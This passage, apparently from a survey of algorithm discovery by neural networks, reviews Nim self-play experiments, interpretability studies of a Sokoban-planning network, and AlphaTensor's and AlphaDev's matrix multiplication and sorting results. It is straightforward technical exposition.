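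An expert must also handle positions in which the players have removed some single counters and left the heap of 2 alone. If an even number of single counters remain, the winning move is to take both counters from the heap of 2. If an odd number remain, it is to take one. With 57 single counters, for example, taking both loses. An expert therefore has to work out the parity of up to 100 heaps, which the champion never needs to do.

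The five-heap results show the same split on an ordinary board. The winning first move takes the whole heap of 9, and the policy network gave it a probability of 97.9 per cent. After that move, at most 384 of the 3,840 positions can occur. A board of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9 is not one of them. The only winning move there cuts the 9 to 2, but the network gave 97.4 per cent to cutting it to 1.

More search did not correct this mistake. The winning move received about nine of roughly 4.2 million simulations (0.00021 per cent). The value network correctly rated the favoured move as bad, but it probably gave the wrong value to the position after the winning move, since the search would have returned to that move more often if the network had rated it as good.

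With six heaps, the results varied by position. The policy network gave 92.8 per cent probability to a winning first move. On a board of 1, 3, 3, 5, 4 and 10, the four moves it rated highest all lost, but the search found the winning move within 65,536 simulations. The network favoured its top moves less strongly there, which left the search more room to explore.

On the starting board with seven heaps, the policy network spread its probability almost evenly over the 49 legal moves. Three of them win: taking 3 from the heap of 9, 7 from the heap of 11, or 11 from the heap of 13. The paper prints 7 instead of 3 for the heap of 9, but that move would leave a nim-sum of 4. The other two winning moves received only 1.15 and 0.65 per cent of 4.2 million simulations. The seven-heap program was therefore not a champion either, despite its higher rating.

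### Separating parity from reinforcement learning

Poor play could come from the training procedure or from the networks' difficulty with parity. To separate the two, Zhou and Riis replaced the networks with tables that stored a policy and value for every position, and kept the other settings. On five heaps, the tables reached about 80 per cent accuracy on both policy and value. The networks' value accuracy was similar, but their policy accuracy was about half that of the tables.

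This is good evidence that self-play produced useful information about moves on the small board and that the network failed to learn it. It is weaker evidence about seven heaps. Training for 500 rounds of 100 games gives 50,000 games. If these games are as long as random ones, each position gets about 130 visits with five heaps but only 1.2 with seven. A table would also do poorly with so few visits, because the values stored for one position cannot be applied to another. A network that computed the nim-sum would not need repeated visits, but the five-heap experiment does not show whether a network would find it with more training.

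Their other experiment used the same network on a modified game. One player could take counters only from the heaps of 1, 5 and 9, and the other only from the heaps of 3 and 7. A player with no counters left to take loses. The best strategy is to take one counter each turn, which makes the player's supply last as long as possible. Within ten rounds, the policy network put most of its probability on such moves for both players.

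The result shows that the program could learn from the same input and the same kind of self-play. But besides not requiring parity, this game is easier than Nim because a player can ignore the opponent's heaps and the sizes of nonempty heaps. A better control would be a game in which the best move depends on comparing every heap but not on parity.

Zhou and Riis also expect the difficulty to extend to other impartial games, in which both players always have the same moves available. The Sprague–Grundy theorem shows that every finite impartial game in which the last player to move wins is equivalent to a single Nim heap. But this equivalence doesn't make the games equally hard to learn. If players take one to three counters from a single heap, for example, the winning rule is to leave a multiple of four.

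### Input format and network design

The most obvious objection is that the input has one symbol per counter, so the network must count each heap, convert the count into binary and then combine the columns. People who know the nim-sum would start from binary numbers.

That choice was already controversial in 2017, when the logician Harvey Friedman asked whether an AI could discover perfect Nim play. John Schulman, a deep-learning researcher, trained networks to calculate the nim-sum of up to ten heaps, each written as five binary digits. Both network designs he tried worked. Shipman (2017) replied in *NIM/Deep Learning* that binary coding was "cheating" if the network could read the digits. The objection has some merit when the question is rediscovery, because binary input supplies part of the method. Schulman also trained his networks on correct answers, so they did not have to discover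 the nim-sum from wins and losses. He expected self-play to need a huge number of examples but saw no fundamental reason it would fail.

Binary input did not solve the problem in Riis's later experiments. He trained a feedforward network on a million positions, each with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters, and gave it all the winning moves for each position. After 200 passes through the training data, it chose a winning move about 7.9 per cent of the time, close to the rate for random legal moves. Neither unary input nor wrong labels from self-play can explain this failure. Schulman succeeded with fewer heaps and with networks trained to output the nim-sum instead of a move, so the two results don't conflict.

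*Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2024) also reports low accuracy in predicting winning moves, with most models below 20 per cent on games that started with 5 to 15 heaps. But the researchers first trained those models on simple simulated patterns, then trained only the input and output layers on Nim. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a network trained fully on the game would perform.

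The network in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) plays three-heap Nim with weights that its designers constructed directly, without training. They checked every possible sequence of replies and found that it never loses from any of the 448 winning positions with heaps of up to 7. A network can therefore represent the winning rule at that size, and the open question is whether training can find the weights. Zhou and Riis describe the difficulty of learning Nim as a representational bottleneck, meaning that the network cannot easily express the rule, but this is too strong for small boards.

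Riis proves that networks with a fixed number of layers and tightly limited weights and thresholds cannot calculate the nim-sum for boards of unlimited size. The theorem does not cover ordinary networks like those in his experiments, or a particular board with seven heaps. An LSTM could in principle keep a running nim-sum as it reads the board. In the 2023 experiments, an LSTM with just 16 units learned parity perfectly on random strings of 20 bits. More runs failed on longer strings, even with a mixture of easy and hard examples.

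The LSTM may still have been a poor choice. Reordering the heaps doesn't affect who is winning, but an LSTM reads them in order and has to learn that the order is irrelevant. Zhou and Riis suggest trying networks that ignore order by design. They found that adding more LSTM layers often destabilised training, and acknowledge that they did not test the full range of designs and settings.

### More games or more search

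They also say they did not aim to prove that AlphaZero-style programs can never master Nim. They ran the training simulations on eight processors, and the roughly 50,000 games gave the seven-heap network little practice per position. A much larger run might improve its play, but with enough games a network could also memorise most of the 645,120 positions. Researchers would therefore need to test it on positions missing from training to show that it had rediscovered the rule.

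The search budget during training was also small. One hundred simulations is about two for each legal first move on the seven-heap board. Zhou and Riis's tests with 4.2 million simulations used networks that had already finished training, so they don't show what a larger budget during training would achieve. A search large enough to solve the game would give the policy network correct targets, but Riis's 20-heap result suggests that correct targets may not be enough on larger boards.

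In chess, search can often correct a poor first guess. Zhou and Riis tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, on an artificial position that imitates a small game of Nim. Its policy network gave a losing move a probability of 50.4 per cent, but its value network rated the right move highly, and the search found that move after a few steps. Search could not help the seven-heap program in this way because both its networks were uninformative. Its 4.2 million simulations were more than six times the number of possible positions. A program that worked backwards from the empty board and recorded each position as winning or losing could have solved the game with far less computation.

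### Learning a reply instead of the nim-sum

Riis found that showing a network the previous position as well as the current one made the 20-heap task learnable. The previous position always had a nim-sum of zero, and a random move by the opponent produced the current one. With a million labelled examples, the two-position network eventually chose a winning reply 99.998 per cent of the time.

The network could do this without calculating the nim-sum of the whole board. Suppose the heaps are 3, 5 and 6, which have a nim-sum of zero, and the opponent cuts the 5 to 4. In binary, 101 has become 100, so only the ones column has changed. The reply must change the same column in another heap, here by cutting the 3 to 2. The network needs to compare the two positions to find the heap that changed, then find a move in another heap that changes the same columns.

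This rule works only if the previous position had a nim-sum of zero. By itself, it cannot identify a winning first move from an arbitrary board, so near-perfect accuracy on this task does not make the network an expert. Riis also trained the network on correct replies instead of game results, and he leaves discovery through self-play to a separate study.

In another experiment, Riis trained a network to imitate four simple policies he had designed. The first removes one counter at a time. If both players follow it, the first player wins exactly when the total number of counters is odd, so the result gives the last binary digit of the nim-sum. The other policies remove 2, 4 or 8 counters where they can, and their results give the remaining digits. Playing out one game with each policy was enough to classify all 2,000 large-board test positions correctly as winning or losing. Using only the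 first policy gave 76.8 per cent accuracy, because it misses winning positions whose nim-sum is even. However, Riis had supplied the decomposition into binary digits, which a program learning by self-play would have had to discover.

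## Sokoban: a planning procedure found inside a trained network

Researchers trained a network to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, without giving it a search program, and later found a procedure inside it that resembles one. Researchers have also traced much of that procedure to particular weights. The Nim program, by contrast, could look ahead because its designers had built a tree search into it. The Sokoban network also learned from reward alone, whereas LEHD, the routing network that looks several steps ahead, learned from solved tours.

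### The puzzle and a textbook solver

A Sokoban level is a grid of floor and wall squares with some boxes and an equal number of targets. The player moves one square at a time and wins by getting every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead if no wall or other box is in the way. The player can't pull boxes.

The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a single push can make a level unsolvable. A box in a corner is stuck, for example, because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. Other mistakes are harder to see. For *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) designed levels in which one box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor.

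A* is a standard search algorithm for puzzles like Sokoban. Each state it considers specifies the locations of the player and all the boxes.

1. Keep a list of open states, which are positions the search has reached but not yet explored. At first it contains only the starting position.
2. Take the open state with the lowest g + h, where g is the number of moves made so far and h is an estimate of how many more the solution needs.
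3. Add the new positions that one move from this state can reach.
4. Repeat until the state taken from the list has every box on a target.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran A* on their levels. They estimated the number of moves remaining, h, by adding up each box's distance to its nearest target, ignoring walls. A state reached in 6 moves, with boxes 3 and 2 squares from their nearest targets, scores 6 + 3 + 2 = 11. A* explores it before a state reached in 4 moves with boxes 5 and 4 squares away, which scores 13. One move brings at most one box one square closer, so h never overestimates, and the first solution A* finds is always a shortest one. Solving a level took from a few seconds to 15 minutes on one processor.

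### A network with no planner built in

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network, called DRC for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. Its training is model-free, meaning the network is not given a simulator of the game or trained to predict the next position. The learning algorithm is related to REINFORCE and uses the network's own estimate of future reward as the baseline.

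The network's memory consists of channels, which are grids with one number for each square of the board. The most studied version, DRC(3,3), has three layers with 32 channels each. Each layer updates its channels with kernels, small tables of weights that combine the values in a 3 × 3 block of squares into a new value for the middle square. The same weights apply everywhere on the board, and a signal usually spreads one square per update. All three layers run three times before each move, and the memory carries over to the next move.

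This design contains no planner, but it suits a game in which each push affects only neighbouring squares. In Guez and colleagues' tests, DRC(3,3) solved 99 per cent of unseen four-box levels. A version without the grid-shaped memory solved 74 per cent, and three networks modelled on planning solved between 56 and 84 per cent.

The objective is nearly clean. The player gets 10 points for solving a level, loses a small amount for each move, gains 1 point for putting a box on a target and loses 1 for taking it off. The points for single boxes reward progress as well as success, and even favour the push that blocks the corridor, but they contain no information about how to search.

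### Extra time before the first move

Guez and colleagues first looked for planning in the network's behaviour. They made the player stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, while the network kept running on the same picture. With these extra steps, the network solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) and found that six of these "thinking steps" raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent. Using more than 16 steps reduced the benefit slightly. Without thinking steps, the network pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early on levels that it solved only with them. The extra computation seems to help mainly by preventing hasty pushes.

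Even without forced waiting, the player sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box, although every move costs reward. Most loops begin within the first five steps of a level, and six thinking steps removed about 75 per cent of these early loops. When the researchers replaced individual loops with the same number of thinking steps, the player made the same moves as it had after the loop for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels. Most loops therefore appear to give the network time to compute, although some may be accidental.

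### Reading the plan and changing it

Both research groups used linear probes to find out what the network computes during this time. For each square, one probe predicts which way the player will next push a box off it, if at all, and another predicts the player's own movements. Taufeeque and colleagues scored the probes by F1, which penalises both missed moves and false alarms. The box probe scored 86.4 per cent and the player probe 72.3 per cent. The box probe could predict at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps before they happened, and its predictions became more accurate during thinking steps.

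Bush and colleagues trained a separate DRC(3,3), and most of their probes read only 32 numbers per square from inside the network. These probes did far better than probes that read the board, so the network must have computed much of the information. The directions decoded from the network usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In several examples, a route grew forward from a box or backward from a target, and the network replaced routes that turned out to be impossible.

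The plan is a map of directions rather than a list of future actions. Bush and colleagues also trained probes to predict the player's action one to ten steps ahead, but these beat the baseline only slightly.

The test of whether the network uses the map included 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. Without intervention, the network took the short route. The intervention changed the network's activations to mark the short route as unused and to mark the correct direction of travel on the first square of the long route. The table shows the percentage of levels that the network then solved by the long route. The control changed the activations by random vectors of similar size.

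| Layer changed | Player's route | Control | Box's route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The researchers marked only the first square of the long route, so the network had to compute the rest. This is good evidence that it used the altered map to plan rather than just following an altered next move.

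They also used the method to improve the network's play. The network solved none of their 200 corridor levels without thinking steps, but it solved most of them when it had enough steps. When they added the directions that a finished plan would contain, it solved some of these levels without thinking steps.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested interventions on difficult standard levels. Changing the box plan redirected the box as intended in 49.3 per cent of cases. Because the network often did not follow changes that would have trapped a box, they also counted how often at least one of the three alternative directions worked. At least one worked in 82.5 per cent of cases for boxes but 20.7 per cent for the player's movements, which suggests that the player's route mostly follows from the plan for the boxes.

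### How the network builds a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later studied the same network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and found that they could read its plan without probes. They inspected all 96 channels and found that 59, which they call path channels, store parts of the plan. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means that a box on that square will go right. Other path channels store the player's movements or combine several directions.

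The network builds a plan roughly as follows:

1. Start. Kernels that read the picture of the board activate path channels around the boxes, the targets and the player.
2. Extend. Plan-extension kernels copy this activation to neighbouring squares. If "box right" is active on one square, a forward kernel activates it on the next square to the right, and a backward kernel on the square to the left. Paths therefore grow from boxes towards targets and from targets towards boxes.
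3. Turn. Other kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's. They are weaker, so a path tends to go straight until something stops it.
4. Stop. Walls and other obstacles add negative values, which keep paths from running through them.
5. Prune. The extension kernels also carry negative values, so a dead end weakens the path that led to it.
6. Choose. Where two directions compete on the same square, each reduces the other's activation until the stronger one wins.
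7. Act. The box plan passes to the player's channels, shifted by one square because the player stands behind the box. Further channels pick out the next move.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how pruning works. Suppose straight kernels pass on 0.8 of a value in either direction and turn kernels pass on 0.3. A box on square A has a value of 1 for "right", which would take it to square B. On B, "right" gets 0.8 and "down" gets 0.3. The path continues to square C, where "right" gets 0.64, but a wall just beyond C contributes −1.5. The total on C is −0.86, and the backward kernel passes 0.8 of this, or −0.69, to B. This lowers "right" on B to 0.11, so "down" now has the higher value.

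The researchers tested pruning by making the negative values at a wall positive. In one large level, the plan then ran straight through the wall. Over 512 levels, the same change kept the neighbouring part of the path from fading in 85 per cent of cases for long-term channels, which hold moves more than about ten steps ahead, but in only 49 per cent for short-term channels. Negative values in short-term channels also come from competition between directions, which may explain the lower figure, but the researchers did not separate the two causes.

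The researchers tested the competition on a level with two equally good routes. Normally, one route soon suppressed the other. After they removed the kernels connecting the two directions, both routes stayed active.

Two boxes may need to cross the same square in different directions at different times, which would be a problem for a single map of directions. The network handles this by keeping the later move in a long-term channel, where it doesn't compete with the earlier move, and transferring it to a short-term channel after the first box has passed.

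To measure how much the path channels matter, the researchers erased their state from the previous step, leaving only what the network could recompute. The solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the state of the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing 37 random path channels lowered it by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

Directly editing the box channels changed the player's action as intended in 86.3 per cent of cases, slightly more often than the best probe-based edits. Edits to one group of next-action channels worked in 99.7 per cent of cases, but this is weak evidence about planning because those channels lie just before the output.

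### Compared with textbook search

The network shares several parts with textbook search, but it puts them together differently.

| | A* | DRC(3,3) |
|---|---|---|
| What it stores | Complete positions in a list of open states | Directions on one map of the board |
| Effects of moves | Exact rules supplied by a programmer | Learned kernels that capture part of the rules |
| What it extends next | The state with the lowest g + h | Many path ends at once |
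| Dead ends | Goes to another state on the list | Weakens the path from its far end |
| Final choice | The fewest moves | The strongest activation, usually on the path that connects first |

Extending paths from both ends is a known technique called bidirectional search. If a route is ten squares long and each end advances one square per round, the ends meet after five rounds instead of ten. But textbook bidirectional search works with complete positions, while the network extends routes for individual boxes across the map.

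In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the network did not search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. They had found no separate value for each plan, and the number of thinking steps a level needed was only weakly related to the number of states A* explored. The later study found rival routes active at the same time and a mechanism for choosing between them, but the choice still doesn't depend on a single score for each complete plan.

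Taufeeque and colleagues think that path activations resemble a value function, an estimate of future reward, because they spread information about good and bad outcomes along a route. A proper estimate would fall as a route got longer, since every move reduces the reward, but these activations do not measure length. The network usually picks the shorter route because that route's ends meet sooner.

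The researchers confirmed this by giving the network two partly completed routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each was missing two squares, the network chose the longer route. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. A* would have compared the total lengths. The network's method is more like breadth-first search, which explores outwards one move at a time in all directions and also finds short routes by reaching the goal along them first.

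DRC(3,3) also differs from A* on larger boards. A* follows the same steps on a board of any size, though it may take far too long. DRC(3,3) was trained on 10 × 10 boards and, with a new output stage that accepts other sizes, solved simple zigzag levels only up to 15 × 15. The explanation is that activation fades as paths get longer. Guided by this explanation, the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2, and the network then solved zigzag levels up to 25 × 25, which is strong evidence that the explanation is right. Larger multipliers could make the plan get stuck or become chaotic.

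The network is therefore better described as similar to textbook search than as a rediscovery of A* or standard bidirectional search. It has learned recognisable parts of search, including a partial model of how boxes move, but it is not guaranteed to find a solution. In one level, it kept trying to put two boxes on the same target. Its advantage is speed. Guez and colleagues report that a larger DRC solved 80 per cent of the hardest levels in under 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94 per cent in 10 hours.

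### What remains unexplained

The account explains the network's pathfinding for a single box much better than its coordination of several boxes. Sometimes the player pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, which saves walking. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot explain how the network decides when to switch. They also found that moving the player by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, can change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. Another 21 channels have no clear interpretation.

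This gap matters because the order of pushes is often what makes Sokoban hard. In the corridor levels, each box has an easy route to a target, but one route blocks the other. Bush and colleagues' interventions there suggest that the network detects such conflicts in or just after its second layer, but they did not identify the mechanism. A stronger test of the whole account would be to write a program using only the known steps and measure how often it chooses the same actions as the network on levels like these.

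Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more DRC(3,3) networks from different random starting weights and found path channels and extension kernels in all of them. Most also had the same pattern of competition between directions. This supports the view that there are few good strategies, at least for this design. The design may be part of the reason, since its kernels mostly pass information between neighbouring squares, which makes it natural to build a path one square at a time.

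Evidence from other designs is less detailed. Bush and colleagues found similar maps of planned moves in DRCs with one and nine layers, and changing those maps altered the networks' behaviour. They got similar results with a ResNet, which has no memory between moves. Its plan developed from layer to layer within a single move and showed signs of growing from both ends. Taufeeque and colleagues tested another ResNet, where a box probe scored 84.5 per cent, close to the score for DRC(3,3), but the plan did not improve from one step to the next.

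These networks may therefore share a form of plan but build it differently. The detailed kernel analysis covers only DRC(3,3), and both ResNets, like DRC(3,3), pass information between neighbouring squares. Testing a transformer, which can compare distant squares directly, would help show how much of the procedure comes from Sokoban and how much from the network's design.

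## Matrix multiplication and sorting: known and new algorithms found by search

Researchers had to trace the Sokoban network's weights to find out what procedure it follows. Systems trained to find ways of multiplying matrices or sorting numbers are easier to check because their output is itself an algorithm, which anyone can test for correctness and compare step by step with a known one. Working out how the network found that algorithm is still as hard as interpreting any other network.

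### Seven products instead of eight

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. The school method for multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices, A and B, uses eight products, two for each of the four entries of the result, C. For example, the top left entry is c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁. In 1969, Volker Strassen published a method that needs only seven products, shown below as written in *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (Perminov, 2026). The last column uses A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).

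| Product | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| m₁ | (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂) | 5 × 13 = 65 |
| m₂ | (a₂₁ + a₂₂) b₁₁ | 7 × 5 = 35 |
| m₃ | a₁₁ (b₁₂ − b₂₂) | 1 × (−2) = −2 |
| m₄ | a₂₂ (b₂₁ − b₁₁) | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| m₅ | (a₁₁ + a₁₂) b₂₂ | 3 × 8 = 24 |
| m₆ | (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂) | 2 × 11 = 22 |
| m₇ | (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂) | (−2) × 15 = −30 |

The entries of C are then

- c₁₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇ = 19
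- c₁₂ = m₃ + m₅ = 22
- c₂₁ = m₂ + m₄ = 43
- c₂₂ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆ = 50

The school method gives the same results, for instance 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19.

Strassen's method uses 18 additions and subtractions where the standard method uses four, so it doesn't help with 2 × 2 matrices of small numbers, but it saves time when the entries are themselves large matrices, which take much longer to multiply than to add. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so applying the method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 products instead of 64. For n × n matrices, the number of products grows as n^2.807 instead of n³.

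### Multiplication as a game

The search for such methods can be turned into a game played on a tensor, here a table of numbers with three indices. The tensor for 2 × 2 multiplication has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 entries, one for each combination of an entry of A, an entry of B and an entry of C. A tensor entry is 1 if the product of those entries of A and B is a term in the sum for that entry of C, and 0 otherwise. Eight of the 64 are 1.

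Each move subtracts one simple piece from the tensor. Each piece represents a single product, in which the algorithm multiplies a combination of A's entries by a combination of B's entries and adds the result, with chosen signs, to some entries of C. The game ends when every entry of the tensor is zero. The subtracted pieces then add up to the original tensor, so they form a correct algorithm, and the number of moves equals the number of products.

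Good moves can be hard to recognize because they may increase the number of nonzero entries in the tensor. The piece for Strassen's m₂ removes a₂₁b₁₁ from c₂₁, as required, but it also creates three unwanted entries that later moves must cancel, so the total rises from eight to ten. A greedy player who always cleared as many entries as possible would remove one per move and reproduce the school method.

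Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, trained AlphaTensor to play this game. Every move earns a reward of −1. A player that runs out of moves also loses one point for each move that one simple way of finishing would take. The objective is therefore clean. AlphaTensor combines a neural network with tree search, as the Nim program did. Most matrix sizes allow more than 10¹² moves, so the search considers only a sample generated by the network.

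AlphaTensor learned from examples as well as from reward. Fawzi and colleagues made 5 million tensors by adding up random pieces and trained the network to recover those pieces. Combining the two kinds of training worked much better than using either one alone. The network learns from the random examples how to take tensors apart in general, but the examples are not solutions to matrix multiplication. Google DeepMind describes AlphaTensor as starting without any knowledge of existing matrix multiplication algorithms, but the researchers did supply some mathematics. They rewrote each tensor in about 100,000 equivalent forms, and a solution to any one of them converts into a solution to the original.

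### One best method or thousands

AlphaTensor found a seven-product method for multiplying 2 × 2 matrices. It must be equivalent to Strassen's method because, as Perminov notes, seven is the minimum and all seven-product methods are equivalent. Two methods are equivalent if a few standard changes turn one into the other, such as reordering the products, doubling one factor while halving another, or applying the method to transformed matrices and then undoing the transformation. Any system that achieves the best possible score on this problem has therefore rediscovered Strassen's method.

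AlphaTensor also rediscovered the discrete Fourier transform, a standard tool for splitting a signal into frequencies. The cyclic convolution of two lists of n numbers normally takes n² products, but only n after this transform. Fawzi and colleagues gave AlphaTensor the tensor for cyclic convolution in arithmetic modulo 17. For all three lengths they tested, it found solutions with n products, and the coefficients were those of the Fourier transform and its inverse. A standard uniqueness theorem implies that all solutions with n products are the same except for order and scale.

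For 3 × 3 matrices, matching the best known number of products is much weaker evidence of rediscovery. The best known methods use 23 products, and Julian Laderman published the first in 1976. Fawzi and colleagues list Laderman's method among AlphaTensor's rediscoveries, but the comparison they print with this claim gives only the number of products. Perminov counts at least 78,634 methods with 23 products, no two of them equivalent.

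Perminov tells methods apart by their rank patterns. Each product has three small tables of coefficients, one each for A, B and C, and the rank of a table is its number of independent rows. In Strassen's m₃, the table for A has a single nonzero entry, so its rank is 1. In m₁, the table for A has a 1 in two opposite corners, so its rank is 2. Changing a method into an equivalent one never alters the overall pattern of these ranks, so methods with different patterns can't be equivalent. Methods that aren't equivalent can still share a pattern, and one earlier collection of 17,376 different methods has only 387 patterns.

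Before AlphaTensor, the only known method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic with 49 products was Strassen's applied twice. AlphaTensor found more than 14,000 others, none equivalent to another. They all earn the same reward, so one could not have predicted from the objective alone which one a search would return. A system trained on both ordinary and modulo-2 arithmetic found a different selection of ordinary methods from one trained on ordinary arithmetic alone, though with the same numbers of products.

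A more specific reward can determine which of these methods the search finds. When Fawzi and colleagues added a reward for speed on a particular chip, AlphaTensor found 4 × 4 methods that ran faster than Strassen's method applied twice, despite using more additions. The compiler, which translates the method into instructions for the chip, could combine those additions efficiently. A method tuned for one chip did less well on another.

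AlphaTensor also found new methods for multiplying a vector by a small skew-symmetric matrix, in which each entry is minus its mirror image across the diagonal. The researchers saw a pattern in the solutions for sizes 3 to 6, extended it to every size n and proved that it works. The resulting algorithm takes (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 products, or 54 for n = 10. For large n, this is about half as many as earlier methods need.

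### Where the records stand

AlphaTensor's best-known result is a method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 47 products in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. The method doesn't carry over to ordinary numbers, where, for example, a term added twice doesn't disappear as it does modulo 2.

| Matrices | Best before AlphaTensor | AlphaTensor | Best known in 2026 |
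|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 × 3 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| 4 × 4, modulo 2 | 49 | 47 | 47 |
| 4 × 4, ordinary | 49 | 49 | 48 |

Perminov reports a recent proof that 23 is the minimum number of multiplications needed to multiply two 3 × 3 matrices, both in modulo-2 arithmetic and for any method with whole-number coefficients. If fractions are allowed, the minimum could still be 21 or 22.

The first method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications needed complex numbers. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed that requirement. The new version works in any arithmetic that allows division by 2. Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026) cut its additions and other minor operations from 315 to 204 in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*. AlphaTensor could not have found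 these versions as published, because they use halves as coefficients and it considered only whole numbers.

Later work also shows that reaching 47 products doesn't require a trained network. In *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F₂*, Medley, Gokul and colleagues (2026) start from the school method's 64 products and make random changes that keep the method correct. Suppose one product, x × y, goes to output p, and another, x × z, goes to output q. The search can instead send x × y to both outputs and x × (z − y) to q. Both outputs stay the same. Occasionally a rewritten factor is zero, and the search drops that product. It sometimes adds a product to escape a dead end.

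All 20 timed runs on one graphics processor reached 47 products, averaging 40 seconds with a shortcut for spotting redundant products and 78 seconds without it. The search benefited from newer hardware, settings tuned to the problem, and its designers' knowledge that 47 was possible. Random searches of this kind have also beaten AlphaTensor's modulo-2 record for 5 × 5 matrices, and the current record is 93 products. AlphaTensor's 4 × 4 result was new, but a fast random search may not need anything its network learned about matrix multiplication.

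### Quantum circuits and Karatsuba's method

*Quantum Circuit Optimization with AlphaTensor* (2024) describes AlphaTensor-Quantum, which applies the same approach to quantum circuits. It tries to minimize the number of resource-intensive gates, or basic operations, in a circuit. Some of the test circuits multiply elements of finite fields, which are number systems used in cryptography. In the original construction, the number of resource-intensive gates grows as m², where m is the number of bits in each element.

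In the 1960s, Anatoly Karatsuba found a way to multiply numbers using fewer products. For 23 × 45, the school method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which takes four products. Karatsuba's method takes three: 2 × 4 = 8, 3 × 5 = 15 and (2 + 3) × (4 + 5) = 45. The middle part of the answer is 45 − 8 − 15 = 22, so the result is 800 + 220 + 15 = 1,035. If longer numbers are split in half repeatedly, doubling their length triples the number of products instead of quadrupling it, so the total for two m-digit numbers grows as m^1.585.

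The number of T gates in AlphaTensor-Quantum's circuits grows at about the same rate as in Karatsuba's method, and the researchers conclude that it found an algorithm with the same complexity. A different arrangement of products could also have that complexity, so this doesn't establish that the algorithm is Karatsuba's. The growth rate also comes from small cases. *Lower T-count with faster algorithms* (2024) notes that AlphaTensor-Quantum requires so much computation that it works only on small circuits. Writing out the products in each circuit and comparing them with Karatsuba's would show whether the two methods are the same.

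### Sorting with fewer instructions

Programs that sort long lists repeatedly call short routines for sorting three, four or five numbers. People usually base these routines on sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of steps that each compare the numbers in two positions and swap them if they are in the wrong order. One network for three numbers compares positions 1 and 2, then 1 and 3, then 2 and 3. It turns 9 8 7 into 8 9 7, then 7 9 8, and finally 7 8 9.

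On a common type of processor, a compare-and-swap takes four instructions: one to save a copy of a number, one to compare, and two that move the numbers only if they are out of order. Sorting three numbers with three compare-and-swaps therefore takes 18 instructions: 12 for the compare-and-swaps, three to read the numbers from memory, and three to write them back.

Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, trained AlphaDev to write such routines one instruction at a time. Like AlphaTensor, it combines a network with tree search. After each instruction, the training program runs the unfinished routine on test inputs and compares the output with the correctly sorted numbers. The reward depends on how correct the output is and on either the routine's length or its measured running time. It gives credit for partial progress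 but contains no hint about compare-and-swap steps. However, the researchers restricted the available instructions and let the routine read and write each memory location only once.

The table gives the number of instructions. The last three routines accept any list up to the stated length.

| Routine | AlphaDev | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Sort 3 | 17 | 18 |
| Sort 4 | 28 | 28 |
| Sort 5 | 42 | 46 |
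| Sort up to 3 | 21 | 33 |
| Sort up to 4 | 37 | 66 |
| Sort up to 5 | 63 | 115 |

AlphaDev's routine for sorting exactly three numbers, A, B and C, is a sorting network with one instruction removed. The network first puts B and C in order, so that B is at most C. Its last two steps then compute the smallest number as min(A, B, C). Because B is at most C, min(A, B) gives the same answer with one fewer instruction. Mankowitz and colleagues describe a similar saving for part of a network that sorts eight numbers. In both cases, AlphaDev kept most of the known method and removed a redundant operation.

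The routine for up to four numbers differs more from the benchmark, which checks the length of the list and then calls a separate network for that length. If there are at least three numbers, AlphaDev's routine sorts the first three, then inserts the fourth, if there is one, in its correct position. The benchmark doesn't do this, but inserting an item into a sorted list is the basic step of insertion sort, a textbook method.

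The developers of a widely used C++ library adopted routines based on AlphaDev's for sorting three, four and five numbers. The new versions were up to 70 per cent faster on lists of five and about 1.7 per cent faster on lists of more than 250,000.

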